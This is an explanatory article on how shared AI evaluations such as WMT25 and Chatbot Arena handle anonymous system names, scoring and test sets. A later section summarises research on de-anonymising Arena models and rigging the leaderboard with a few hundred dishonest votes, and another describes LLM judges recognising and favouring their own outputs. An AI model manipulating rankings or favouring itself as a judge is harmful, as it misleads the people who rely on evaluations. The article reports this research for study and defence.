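# Shared AI evaluations: how anonymous system names and common test sets affect what a leaderboard shows

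## How a shared evaluation is run

In a shared evaluation, several systems take the same test under the same rules so that readers can compare the results. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, usually call this a shared task. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) define a shared task as a community-organised challenge to which teams submit systems that solve a specific task. They note that other fields use the terms challenge, benchmark or evaluation campaign. The result is usually a leaderboard, a published table that ranks the systems by score.

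Shared evaluations go back to the 1980s, when the US standards agency now called NIST began running common tests of speech recognition. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where each team ran the same queries over the same documents and NIST's assessors judged whether the documents found were relevant. A yearly evaluation of machine translation began in 2006, at a workshop where Philipp Koehn and Christof Monz reported human and automatic scores for translation between European languages. After ten years the workshop became the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Koehn and Monz were among the organisers who wrote up the 2025 edition, the twentieth in the series and the tenth as a conference. Shared evaluations are now common. Parra Escartín and colleagues counted 67 at three language-processing conferences in 2020.

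WMT25, the 2025 edition of WMT, hosted ten shared evaluations. The general translation task, the largest in scope, is the main example here because its organisers published the rules, the outputs and the human judgments.

### Who takes part

Organisers choose the task, collect the test material, write the rules and publish the ranking. Entrants are the teams or companies whose systems are being tested. Judges rate each output. They may be paid translators, volunteers on a website, or an automatic metric, which is a program that scores outputs without a human. Most readers (researchers, buyers, journalists) see little besides the leaderboard.

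One person or company often holds several of these roles. Parra Escartín and colleagues list this as a possible conflict of interest, since organisers know the test data and sometimes compete as well. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) discloses a clear case. Tom Kocmi, the lead organiser, works at the AI company Cohere, whose language model Command A was both a system under test and one of two language models that scored the entries automatically. Cohere employees also judged the translations from English into Italian, where Command A came seventh by score. The vote-based leaderboard Arena has a different commercial tie. According to its *FAQ*, the company earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

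### From announcement to system paper

WMT (2025) announced the task on 20 February 2025, with a list of language pairs and draft rules. In March the organisers reversed the direction for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so that systems would translate into those languages, and in May they gave entrants an extra week. They released the source texts on 19 June, and entrants had until 3 July to return translations.

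Each team uploaded its output to a website, where a script checked that the team had translated every document in its chosen languages and kept the paragraph breaks. While submissions were open, the site showed automatic scores without team names, which kept provisional rankings from circulating. Teams could submit more than once, and 36 teams made 96 submissions in total. By 10 July each team had to submit an abstract, choose a track and name one attempt as its primary submission, the only one that counted for the official ranking. The unconstrained track accepted any system, while the constrained track accepted only systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters, built from openly licensed parts, whose makers would release the finished model.

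The organisers then added 24 systems of their own choosing, bringing the total to 60: three online translation services under codes such as ONLINE-B, 20 large language models, and an older translation model called NLLB. These additions let readers compare a university team's model with products already on the market. They also mean that many of the systems listed as participants were not entered by their developers.

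Scoring took two rounds because having people read everything would have cost too much. The task covered about 30 language pairs, 16 with human judges and the rest with automatic scoring only. For each of the 16, automatic metrics first selected about 18 systems, made up of the eight best constrained systems and the best of the remainder. Human annotators then marked the errors in each passage and, for most languages, gave it a score from 0 to 100. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official result.

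The automatic metrics determined which systems people would judge, and they were sometimes badly wrong. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score for translation into Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Command A, well behind it in the automatic ranking, got 74. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that such metrics easily miss. Command A still reached human evaluation, but a good system that the metrics underrate could be cut before any human sees it. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every primary submission except broken outliers, and to publish no preliminary ranking from automatic scores.

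The official result is a separate table for each language pair, in which a system may hold a range of places if the differences are too small to separate it from its neighbours. Because a ranking does not explain why one system did better than another, each team also had to submit a paper describing its system by 14 August, ahead of the conference in November. Three WMT25 entrants supplied no paper or any other information about their systems, and one of them, TranssionTranslate, still holds a place in the human rankings for four language pairs. Another seven teams registered and then withdrew or were disqualified. Parra Escartín and colleagues suspect that some teams in the field withdraw because they fear a poor placing, which would make the published results look slightly better than the work as a whole.

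### Campaign, standing leaderboard, arena

WMT25 is a campaign, meaning a single test with a single deadline, after which the organisers publish the material and collect new texts for the next year. Its news articles dated from February 2025 and its social media posts from March and April, so most systems were unlikely to have been trained on them. Scoring happens once, which makes professional judges affordable. However, the results take months to appear. The translations date from June and July, and the full findings appeared in November.

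A standing leaderboard keeps one fixed test set and stays open, so anyone can run a new system at any time and compare its score with those from earlier years. Well-known test sets of this kind are MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that such tests are cheap and reproducible, which it says is partly why they dominate. It objects that their questions have fixed answers, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot, and that a test set used for years tends to end up in training data.

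Chiang and colleagues built the arena as an alternative that has no test set. A visitor to the website types any prompt, and two unnamed systems answer side by side. Their names appear after the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Votes cast after the names are visible do not count. Between April 2023 and January 2024 the site, then called Chatbot Arena, gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 systems. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a system needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Other groups have adopted the same format. For example, *DSArena* (2026) ranks AI agents that carry out data analysis.

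In the arena, systems share a test only within a single battle. Both answer the same prompt, and the person who wrote it judges the answers. The next pair gets a different prompt from a different person. Two systems on the leaderboard may never have been in the same battle, so comparing their scores depends on the statistical method used to calculate them.

### How votes become a score

Arena scores systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of all systems at once. The share of votes a system wins would be the simplest score, but it would make a system that mostly meets weak opponents look strong. Ernst Zermelo first proposed the model, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

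Each system gets a positive number, its strength. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, the probability that A wins a vote between them is a/(a + b), so a system of strength 3 should beat a system of strength 1 in three votes out of four. A computer then looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the analyst can set one system's strength to any positive number.

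The leaderboard shows points in place of strengths. Arena takes the base-10 logarithm of the strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds 1000; *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces these constants from Arena's own code. The result looks like a chess rating, and Arena describes the conversion as purely cosmetic. On this scale a system that leads another by d points has an expected win rate of

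1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A system with a 100-point lead would thus win about 64% of votes, one with a 200-point lead about 76%, and one with a 10-point lead barely more than 51%. Converting points to percentages this way helps show how much a difference in rank matters. In the December 2023 table in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4-Turbo ranked first of 16 systems with 1217 points and PPLX-7B-Online ranked last with 1016. By the formula, the last system would win about one vote in four against the first. Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Yi-34B-Chat, which were next to each other in the table and three points apart, were almost even.

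LMSYS, the academic group that ran Arena at the time, first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits people, whose skill changes over time. A released language model mostly stays the same, and LMSYS had the complete record of votes, so it made more sense to fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together and ignore their order. The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The new method also required a separate entry for each version of a system. When LMSYS split GPT-4 into its March and June 2023 versions, the older one scored 1201 and the newer 1152. Users may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also considered that the mix of prompts and voters might have changed in the meantime, or that the older version might not have faced the newer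 opponents.

Doubts of this kind come from the conditions under which the scores are sound. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, name three: unbiased sampling, transitivity, and a connected set of comparisons. (Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they disclose this.)

Sampling is unbiased if the votes are a fair sample of how the systems compare. Arena deliberately shows new and leading systems more often, and it corrects for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs that come up frequently. Arena states that this keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the sampling. The weighting does correct for the choice of pairs, but not for who votes. The vote data do not identify the voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out, and one person may have cast many votes. The weighting also does not correct for a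 company testing several versions of a system and publishing only the best score.

Transitivity means that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. The model also predicts by how much: if A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A should beat C in 76%, even if nobody has ever compared them. Singh and colleagues use games to explain why this inference can fail when the task changes. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, we can infer something about Tom and Ronald at chess but nothing about them at tennis. Arena's prompts have changed over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated the possible effect of such a change with four systems over 2,000 battles, in which the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task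 to another. When they retired one system halfway through, the final order of the four differed from the order when all of them stayed throughout. They chose the win probabilities themselves, so the simulation shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is on the real leaderboard.

Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No single ranking fits such votes, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing them into one may give unstable or distorted results. Chiang and colleagues can still compute valid margins of error for the scores that best fit the votes, even when the model does not hold exactly. The scores are therefore a sound summary of the votes as a whole, though they may still mispredict a particular pair.

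The last condition is that a chain of comparisons links every system to every other. If the systems fall into two groups that were never compared with each other, or if one group won every vote between them, the votes do not determine how far apart the groups are, and the estimate does not exist. Retiring old systems leaves fewer comparisons to form these chains. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public systems, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now promises to publish a list of every system it withdraws, which addresses the secrecy but does not supply the missing comparisons.

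### What "A beats B" can mean

People who read a leaderboard will say that A beats B, and they may mean any of three things.

People who say system A is better than system B may mean that A scored higher on the items tested, which is close to a matter of record. In English-to-Chinese translation at WMT25, for example, Algharb averaged 88.4 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 88.2 on one set of texts judged by one set of annotators. Even these scores depend on which items were used. The human judges read only half of the test set, and the organisers had picked the half on which the systems' translations differed most from each other. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget on telling systems apart, but it may produce wider gaps than a random sample of texts would.

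More often, people mean that system A is better at a kind of task, such as translating fiction from English. How far the result supports this depends on how well the test items represent that kind of task. The English fiction at WMT25 was the first two chapters of one amateur story from Archive of Our Own, just under 10,000 words. A system that did well on it may be good at translating fiction in general or may only suit that writer's prose, and two chapters are too little text to tell which. The organisers had many more documents for news, speech and social media, but they selected the texts they expected to be hardest, so a lead in those domains may not carry over to routine work.

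People who call system A better may instead mean that it is the one to use, which also depends on things the score leaves out, such as speed and price. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system at WMT25 by human judgment, but translating the main test set with it cost Kocmi and colleagues about $251, compared with less than $7 for DeepSeek-V3. From Czech into German, Gemini scored 90.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.1, and many buyers would accept the lower score for the lower price.

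Arena has the best claim to measure systems in use because its prompts come from people asking their own questions, as Chiang and colleagues argue. But those people are users of a free chatbot website, and Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers. They also cite a release of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. At the time of their study, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 words of English, so a law firm that wanted to know which system reads long contracts best would have had to run its own test.

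## Deciding who may know which system is which

The organisers of a shared evaluation know which system produced each output, and they have to decide who else should know. They can withhold system names from judges, rival entrants or readers. People tend to call all three anonymisation, but each has its own purpose and drawbacks, and organisers can do one without the others.

| Who does not know | For how long | What this guards against | What it costs |
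|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Until they have scored the outputs | Favouring a brand, an employer or one's own system | Organisers must remove names, shuffle outputs and keep the key secret |
| Rival entrants | While submissions are open | Provisional scores spreading as if they were final | Entrants cannot tell whom they are trailing |
| Readers | For good | Embarrassing weak entrants, or ranking companies that never entered | Outsiders cannot identify the product, repeat the test or spot a conflict of interest |

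### Hiding names from judges

Blinding means that judges do not know whose output they are scoring. It matters because names change ratings, even among experts. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, tested this at a computer science conference. Each submitted paper went to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from a top university and by 2.10 for papers from a top company. A factor of 2.10 would raise a paper's chance of a favourable recommendation from one half to about two thirds.

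Language models that act as judges also react to labels. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the prompt named no author, the models mostly agreed with one another. When it attributed a text to a Chinese author, all four gave lower ratings, and the drop was especially large for the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Both experiments show that the same text can get a different rating when only the name changes, but neither used a leaderboard, so the effect there could be quite different in size.

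In machine translation, the judges have often had a stake in the result. At WMT 2014, they were researchers on the competing teams and a few trusted colleagues, according to *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014). Each team had to complete 100 batches of three ranking tasks for every system it entered. In each task, the judge saw a source sentence, a human translation and the outputs of five unnamed systems in random order, and ranked the outputs from best to worst. Each ranking yields ten pairwise comparisons, so a team supplied about 3,000 comparisons for each system it entered.

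The judges' own systems were among those being judged. Only five systems translated from Czech into English, so anyone who judged that pair saw all five in every task, including their own team's if it had entered. Eighteen systems translated from English into German, so each would appear in about 28% of the tasks. If the judges could see the names, their rankings would be hard to trust.

The organisers had tried outside judges a year earlier, when about two thirds of the judgments came from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no team to favour. For some language pairs, though, those workers agreed with one another much less than the researchers did. Bojar and colleagues went back to using only researchers, who were better informed but had more reason to be partial.

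WMT25 relied mainly on professional translators as judges. For all three language pairs that involved Czech, however, Kocmi and colleagues list the judges as linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague, whose teams entered several systems. One of these, CUNI-MH-v2, finished only 16th from English into Czech, so if the judges favoured it, the effect was not enough to give it a high rank.

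In the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running speech synthesis contest, entrants help to recruit the judges. Teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings, and listeners rate the results. Under the rules, each team should try to find at least ten volunteer listeners, preferably people who work with synthetic speech professionally (Blizzard Challenge, 2023). These volunteers may well recognise a voice their colleagues built, even without a label. For an earlier edition, described in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, King and Karaiskos (2009) also paid students to listen in soundproof booths. They gave entrants a breakdown by type of listener, which would show whether recruited listeners scored differently, but their published results combine all the groups.

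Blinding also lets organisers mix human work with machine output. The Blizzard organisers include recordings of the original speaker to set the top of the rating scale. At WMT25, annotators scored professional translations as well as machine ones, and the human translation reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. That result would be much less convincing if the annotators had known which translation was human.

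### Hiding names from rivals while submissions are open

WMT25's submission site left out team names because Kocmi and colleagues did not want anyone to publish rankings from automatic metrics too early. An entrant could find its own score and see how far it trailed the leader, but not whether the leader was a university group or a large company.

The names stayed hidden only until August, when Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic ranking with names attached, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, so that teams could use it in their system papers. They warned that the ranking might favour systems tuned to the metrics and said that the human results would replace it. Until those results came out in November, about three months later, the only named ranking for Egyptian Arabic put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, although human judges scored it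 3.2 out of 100.

Anonymity on the submission site only delayed the problem. It did prevent the worse outcome of a named table that changed daily and carried no warnings. But organisers who distrust their provisional scores need to withhold system names until the final scores are ready, or publish no preliminary ranking, as WMT planned for 2026.

### Translation services that never get a name

WMT has run its test texts through public translation services for many years and published the results under codes. At WMT25 the codes were ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W. When Kocmi and colleagues introduce these services, they say only that including them is in line with previous years. Bojar and colleagues gave the reason for the codes in 2014. They explained that the organisers had obtained the translations themselves, without the companies submitting them, and therefore anonymised them as in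 earlier years. WMT gave almost the same explanation in 2024.

This is partly fair, since a company that never entered has not agreed to a public ranking and had no chance to choose its best settings or withdraw. But the same is true of the companies behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The organisers also collected those models' translations themselves, yet WMT25 names all three. The reason given in 2014 therefore no longer explains who gets a code. The explanation is probably habit, since WMT itself cites what it did in earlier years.

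Konstantin Dranch, a co-author of the WMT25 findings, gives another reason in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025), a set of slides interpreting the results. He says WMT masks the brands "to avoid competitive optimization", presumably meaning that companies would tune their products to WMT's test if the results carried their names. The code cannot stop a company from doing so, because WMT publishes every system's translations and a company can recognise its own, but it does reduce the publicity a company could gain. But the argument would again apply just as well to Gemini, which Google makes.

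The codes make the results less useful to someone choosing a service. In the preliminary ranking for Egyptian Arabic, ONLINE-B came 9th of 37 systems, ONLINE-W 17th and ONLINE-G 33rd. Those ranks are based on automatic scores, some of which human judges overturned, but a gap of 24 places would still interest a buyer. In the human evaluation, ONLINE-B did well in some languages, placing third or fourth from English into Serbian. A publisher in Belgrade can learn from WMT25 that there is a good public service for Serbian, but can't find out which one it is.

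Readers cannot be sure what kind of technology the codes stand for. Kocmi and colleagues introduce their list of organiser-added systems by saying that all are large language models except NLLB. Taken literally, that includes the three services. Dranch classes the same services as neural machine translation engines, an older type of system built only to translate, and contrasts them with large language models. The preliminary ranking lists their size as a question mark. In 2014 the organisers said they did not know how such systems worked inside, so they placed them in the category with no limits on training data.

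People draw conclusions about products even when the systems are anonymous. Dranch writes that large language models beat the older engines throughout, gives Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex as examples, and adds that the ONLINE codes represent the commercial engines. Readers cannot check the claim for these brands because they have no key linking the three codes to them. Yandex also entered a system under its own name, which makes the claim about Yandex even harder to interpret. The claim that language models beat the older engines holds only for the best models. From English into Bhojpuri, for example, ONLINE-B came fourth of 35 in the automatic ranking, ahead of Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1.

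The translations are public, so anyone can rescore ONLINE-B's output with a different metric or different judges. But nobody can reproduce that output without knowing which service it came from, and even then it might be impossible, because online services change without notice. ONLINE-B refers to whatever system one company was running when the organisers collected its translations in the summer of 2025.

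A permanent code can also hide a conflict of interest. Microsoft's annotators judged the translations into Chinese and Japanese at WMT25, and Microsoft sells an online translation service. Readers cannot tell whether that service was one of the three coded systems. They could at least criticize Cohere's position at WMT25, because both the judges' employer and the system were named.

### The same letter in another year

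A reader who finds ONLINE-B in several editions of WMT may want to trace its progress. The set of letters has changed. It was A, B, C and G in 2014. In 2019 it included A, B, G, X and Y, which all have scores in *SAO WMT19 Test Suite* (2019), a separate test on audit reports. By 2024 the set was A, B, G and W, and in 2025 A was no longer included.

The phrase about consistency with earlier years suggests, but does not guarantee, that a letter stays with one company. Even if it does, the company's product could change. Bojar and colleagues described ONLINE-B in 2014 as a statistical system, the kind that large neural networks have since replaced. A line on a graph tracking ONLINE-B from 2014 to 2025 might show how one company's service improved, or it might connect two unrelated products.

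In the Blizzard Challenge, a letter does not identify the same team from year to year. In 2009, the organisers assigned the letters E to W to the 19 entrants, so one of them was O. In 2023, O was DeepZen, as the company disclosed in *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), but DeepZen is not among the teams named in 2009.

King and Karaiskos had a better way to connect the years. They included three systems from earlier editions in the 2009 test as benchmarks and said which letters stood for them. They advise against comparing raw scores between years, since the sentences, listeners and competing systems all change. They cautiously suggest that a new system's position relative to the benchmarks may be comparable. WMT could do something similar with any system it can name and run again, which rules out the ONLINE services.

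### Teams that appear as codes

Codes for teams raise different issues, because a team has chosen to enter and can usually reveal itself. ASVspoof is a series of contests for software that detects artificial speech, such as a cloned voice used to get past a bank's voice check. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of the fifth contest, identifies teams by codes such as T45. Its tables link most of the leading teams' codes to papers by those teams, so a reader can look up who T45 is and how its system works.

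Each team keeps the same code throughout the contest, rather than getting a new one for each table, so readers can follow its results from one test to the next. For example, T45 came fourth in detecting fake speech when all teams had to train on the same restricted data, but first when teams could also use models trained on outside data. It also won both versions of a second task, in which a system must both detect fake speech and confirm the speaker's identity.

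In ASVspoof, teams that sent no valid description of their system get no code, only an unlabelled place in the chart, and the contest's policy forbids the organisers to reveal the team or its members. WMT25 published the names of its three undescribed entrants, although most readers would learn very little from two of them, bb88 and ctpc_nlp. The ASVspoof rule gives teams that want credit a reason to write a description, but it also lets a team stay hidden by not sending one.

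A code and a description don't guarantee that anyone can learn from a system. T32 won under restricted training data, but Wang and colleagues cite no paper for it. They report that it combined three sub-systems built on transformers, a type of neural network, and list the method of combining them as unknown. Readers know that T32 beat 10-part and 4-part systems from other teams, but they can find out very little about how.

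The organisers know which team built each system, so they can ask teams to run further tests. An outside researcher cannot do this when a system is listed only by a code and no paper identifies the team. After the contest, Wang and colleagues invited the five best teams in one category to run their systems on speech from earlier contests and from social media, to see whether the results held up on other material. Four teams agreed.

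### Who may ask for anonymity, and when

Some contests let entrants decide whether readers learn their names, and the timing of that decision affects how readers interpret the results. In the speech contest described in *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025), teams that want anonymity register under an anonymous identifier. They have to decide before they know how well they will do, so readers can't infer an entry's quality from its anonymity.

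*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a contest in generating restaurant descriptions from data, which received 62 systems from 17 institutions. The organisers let researchers withdraw or hide their names if their system was in the lower half. Two industry groups withdrew, and another group asked for anonymity after seeing its automatic scores.

Letting only the lower half of entrants stay anonymous was humane and probably encouraged some nervous teams to enter, but it also meant that anonymity revealed a poor result. Companies make up about a third of the entrants in that contest, and a reader comparing them with universities may be missing two weak corporate results.

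Teams also drop out for reasons other than fear of a bad placing. In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, five respondents had considered taking part in a shared task and then pulled out. Respondents cited heavy entry requirements, poor documentation, too much work and systems that were not ready. This is a small group, and people who withdrew out of embarrassment may have been less willing to say so, even anonymously. Still, anonymity would not have helped with the problems that these respondents described.

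Hiding a weak team's name does far less damage than removing its scores. When one team asked to leave the 2009 Blizzard Challenge after the listening test, King and Karaiskos replaced its name with ANON and kept its results. Listeners who rate voices from 1 to 5 adjust to the range they hear, so a mediocre voice sounds better alongside bad ones. ANON's presence in the test had therefore affected the other teams' scores, and a table without it would have been misleading. The organisers considered forbidding teams in future challenges from withdrawing after results were released.

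Teams can also give up their anonymity selectively. DeepZen disclosed its letter when it reported that it had tied for second place in both parts of the 2023 contest, which had 18 and 14 participants. The rules would not have let it advertise that placing, but they require every team to publish a paper. Teams near the bottom have less reason to disclose their letter, so those that stay anonymous are probably weaker than average.

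### Working out the names anyway

Replacing a team's name with a letter hides its identity only if nothing else in the results reveals it. King and Karaiskos listed the named teams in alphabetical order so that the list would not match the letters. They also published how many of the eight tasks each team had completed. Of the 19 entrants, exactly one completed one task, one completed five and one completed six. If a letter stood for the same team in every task, a reader could identify those three teams by counting the tasks in which each letter appeared.

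The ONLINE codes leave similar clues about which service is which. Of the three services, only ONLINE-B appears in the ranking for Bhojpuri, and companies advertise which languages they support. An outsider could also translate the published source texts with each likely service and look for close matches, at least until the services changed. The codes therefore hide the names from casual readers, who might have found them useful, but offer little protection against a competitor willing to spend a few hours identifying the services.

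Judges can sometimes recognise a system by its quality even when its name is hidden. In CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, assessors see group numbers instead of names. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020 as group 427. Its predictions were so much better than the rest that the assessor Andrei Lupas and most others had guessed whose they were, Lupas told Ewen Callaway of *Nature* (2020). This probably did little harm, because CASP compares predictions with structures measured in the laboratory, which an assessor's opinion of DeepMind cannot change. A correct guess could do more harm where the score depends on the judge's taste.

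Annotators may also recognize a system by its style, even if they never learn its name. At WMT25 a single annotator judged all the translations from English into Czech, about 326 passages from each system, which may have been enough to learn each system's habits. Forty annotators shared the translations into Japanese, so one person's liking for a system's style would have had less influence on the result.

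### Arena votes from people who know

Arena hides system names until after the vote, which keeps a brand's reputation from swaying ordinary visitors. This works less well against someone who sets out to identify the systems from their answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell which model had written a reply more than 95% of the time. They then simulated the leaderboard offline and found that a person with this ability could shift a chosen system's place with roughly a thousand votes, about as many as Arena requires before it lists a system.

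Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, arrived at a lower figure, finding that a few hundred dishonest votes were enough to improve a system's position. They tested this by adding such votes to about 1.7 million real ones from the site. Their method used the fact that Arena estimates all scores together, so a vote between two other systems also affects the target's rank. Voting only in the target's own battles should be slower, because the arena has more than 190 systems and any one of them appears in only about 1% of battles.

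Both results come from simulations that assume the site accepts the votes. In practice, getting it to accept them is the difficult part. Huang and colleagues worked on defences with Arena's developers. The site already limited how fast a visitor could vote, blocked automated traffic and looked for suspicious users, and the developers were adding logins and a test to tell people from programs. The researchers estimate that these measures considerably raise the cost of an attack. Min and colleagues also tried several defences and concluded that the problem needed more work.

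A few dishonest votes can reverse the order of two systems whose scores are only a few points apart, but lifting a system from the bottom of the table to the top would take far more. Readers who ignore small differences in rank are therefore largely safe from this kind of manipulation. A company that wants to announce that it ranks first has more to gain from it, and its rivals have more to lose.

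### AI judges and their own outputs

Removing the names may not be enough when a language model scores the entries, because the model may favour text that resembles its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to compare summaries of news articles without saying who had written them. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models also favoured those summaries more. This suggests that recognition causes at least part of the preference.

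WMT25 is a real contest in which to look for the same effect, since two of its automatic judges, Command A and GPT-4.1, were also among the systems tested. Each judge scored translations from 0 to 100 without a human translation for comparison. The preliminary ranking by Kocmi and colleagues includes both judges' scores for every system. Their scores for four well-known models are as follows.

| Translations by | Egyptian Arabic, scored by Command A | Egyptian Arabic, scored by GPT-4.1 | Czech, scored by Command A | Czech, scored by GPT-4.1 |
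|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 75.8 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
| Claude 4 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

GPT-4.1 gave all four models higher scores than Command A did, so its high score for itself does not alone show a bias toward its own translations. Such a bias would make the difference between the two judges' scores larger for GPT-4.1's translations than for other systems'. In Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 5.7 points higher than Command A did, the largest difference for any system in that language, and Gemini's 5.0 points higher. In Czech, the difference was 5.5 points for its own translations and 7.7 for Gemini's. GPT-4.1 ranked Gemini above itself in both languages.

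Command A shows no sign of favouring its own translations. In Arabic it ranked them eighth, while GPT-4.1 ranked them joint third with Claude's. Human judges also ranked Command A third. In Czech, Command A gave its highest score to GPT-4.1.

Two languages are too few to settle the question, and this comparison would not detect a preference that both judges share. In Arabic, GPT-4.1 rated all four of these general-purpose models more highly than Command A did, and rated most of the specialised translation systems lower. GPT-4.1 may favour text like its own, or its ratings may be sound, since many systems had written the wrong variety of Arabic.

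In these data, an AI judge's poor command of a language distorted the scores far more than any preference for its own output. Command A scored the human translation into Icelandic about 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, while human judges ranked that translation first, 20 points ahead of the best machine translation. Kocmi and colleagues think Command A may have underrated it because Cohere had not optimised the model for Icelandic.

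Some entrants had also used the same scoring method as a reward model, so its scores guided their systems' training. Those systems learned to produce outputs that it scores highly, and they will do so even when their names are hidden.

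## Building and protecting the test set

If a system's training data included test items or their answers, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Hiding system names does not prevent this, so organisers collect new material and limit who sees it. They also have to make the test hard enough to separate the systems. The reference answers must be right too, because many scoring methods compare each output with a reference.

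### Where the items come from

Kocmi and colleagues built most of WMT25 from texts that had appeared shortly before the test. For English news, they took only opinion pieces, because their style tends to be more complex than that of plain reporting. For social media, they collected conversations from Mastodon, leaving out accounts that looked like bots or news outlets. Every text had to be originally written in its own language, since translated text differs from native writing and can distort the scores.

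The Japanese fiction was an exception to the preference for recent texts. It consisted of two stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō from 1938 and 1942, chosen partly because they had only recently appeared in the online archive Aozora Bunko. A language model's training data could have included the stories from another source, but the Chinese translations used as references were new.

Mastodon had too little Czech, so the organisers used messages that people had typed into Charles University's translation service and agreed to share. One of the university's entries, CUNI-EdUKate-v1, shares its name with the project in which professionals translated the Czech school exercises for the test. None of the university's systems ranked high enough to suggest that anyone gained from these connections. Still, quite a few people can see test material before entrants officially receive it.

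### How hard the items should be

If every good system scores near the maximum, small chance differences decide the ranking. For news, speech and social media, WMT25's organisers therefore gathered more text than they needed and used a model called sentinel-src-25 to predict, from the source text alone, how well machines would translate it. They averaged the predictions over the paragraphs of each document, kept the hardest documents and read through them to remove garbled ones. For speech, they started with about 2,700 YouTube videos per language and cut a passage of 30 to 50 seconds from each. They discarded 90% of the passages, then checked the rest by hand and discarded about two thirds of those. The English test ended up with 62 passages.

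The scores are consistent with the selection having worked. From English into Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech but 96.8 on fiction, which did not go through the selection because there were too few stories to choose from. But the gap could also arise because the speech came with automatic transcripts full of errors, or because judges who look for errors may give high marks to fiction that is correct but flat.

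A difficulty score also doesn't show what makes a text hard. *TACTICS* (2026) criticises WMT for letting the choice of domain and source determine which linguistic problems appear. It proposes listing the problems in advance, using translators' style guides, and picking texts that cover them. WMT leaves such targeted testing to outside researchers, who contributed six extra test suites in 2025.

Organisers can also try items on existing systems before finalising the test set. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, did this for its June 2026 round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models used in the trial solved none of the ten problems in the final test. A set chosen this way may be harder for the trial models and closely related ones than for other systems. The effect here was probably small, because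 the trial eliminated only two candidate problems, both of which followed easily from existing literature.

### Who writes the reference answers

Several professional agencies translated the WMT25 texts because a different partner sponsored each language pair, so the quality may vary between languages. For Czech speech, the translators first corrected the automatic transcript by watching the video. Entrants received the video and the uncorrected transcript, so a system that used only the transcript could translate it faithfully and still differ from the reference translation.

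The professional translation reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so it is often a flawed standard. From English into Chinese, it scored 82.1, and ten systems scored higher. A metric that rewards similarity to the professional translation cannot give those systems full credit. If the translator translated an idiom literally and a system used the natural Chinese expression, the metric may count the improvement as an error.

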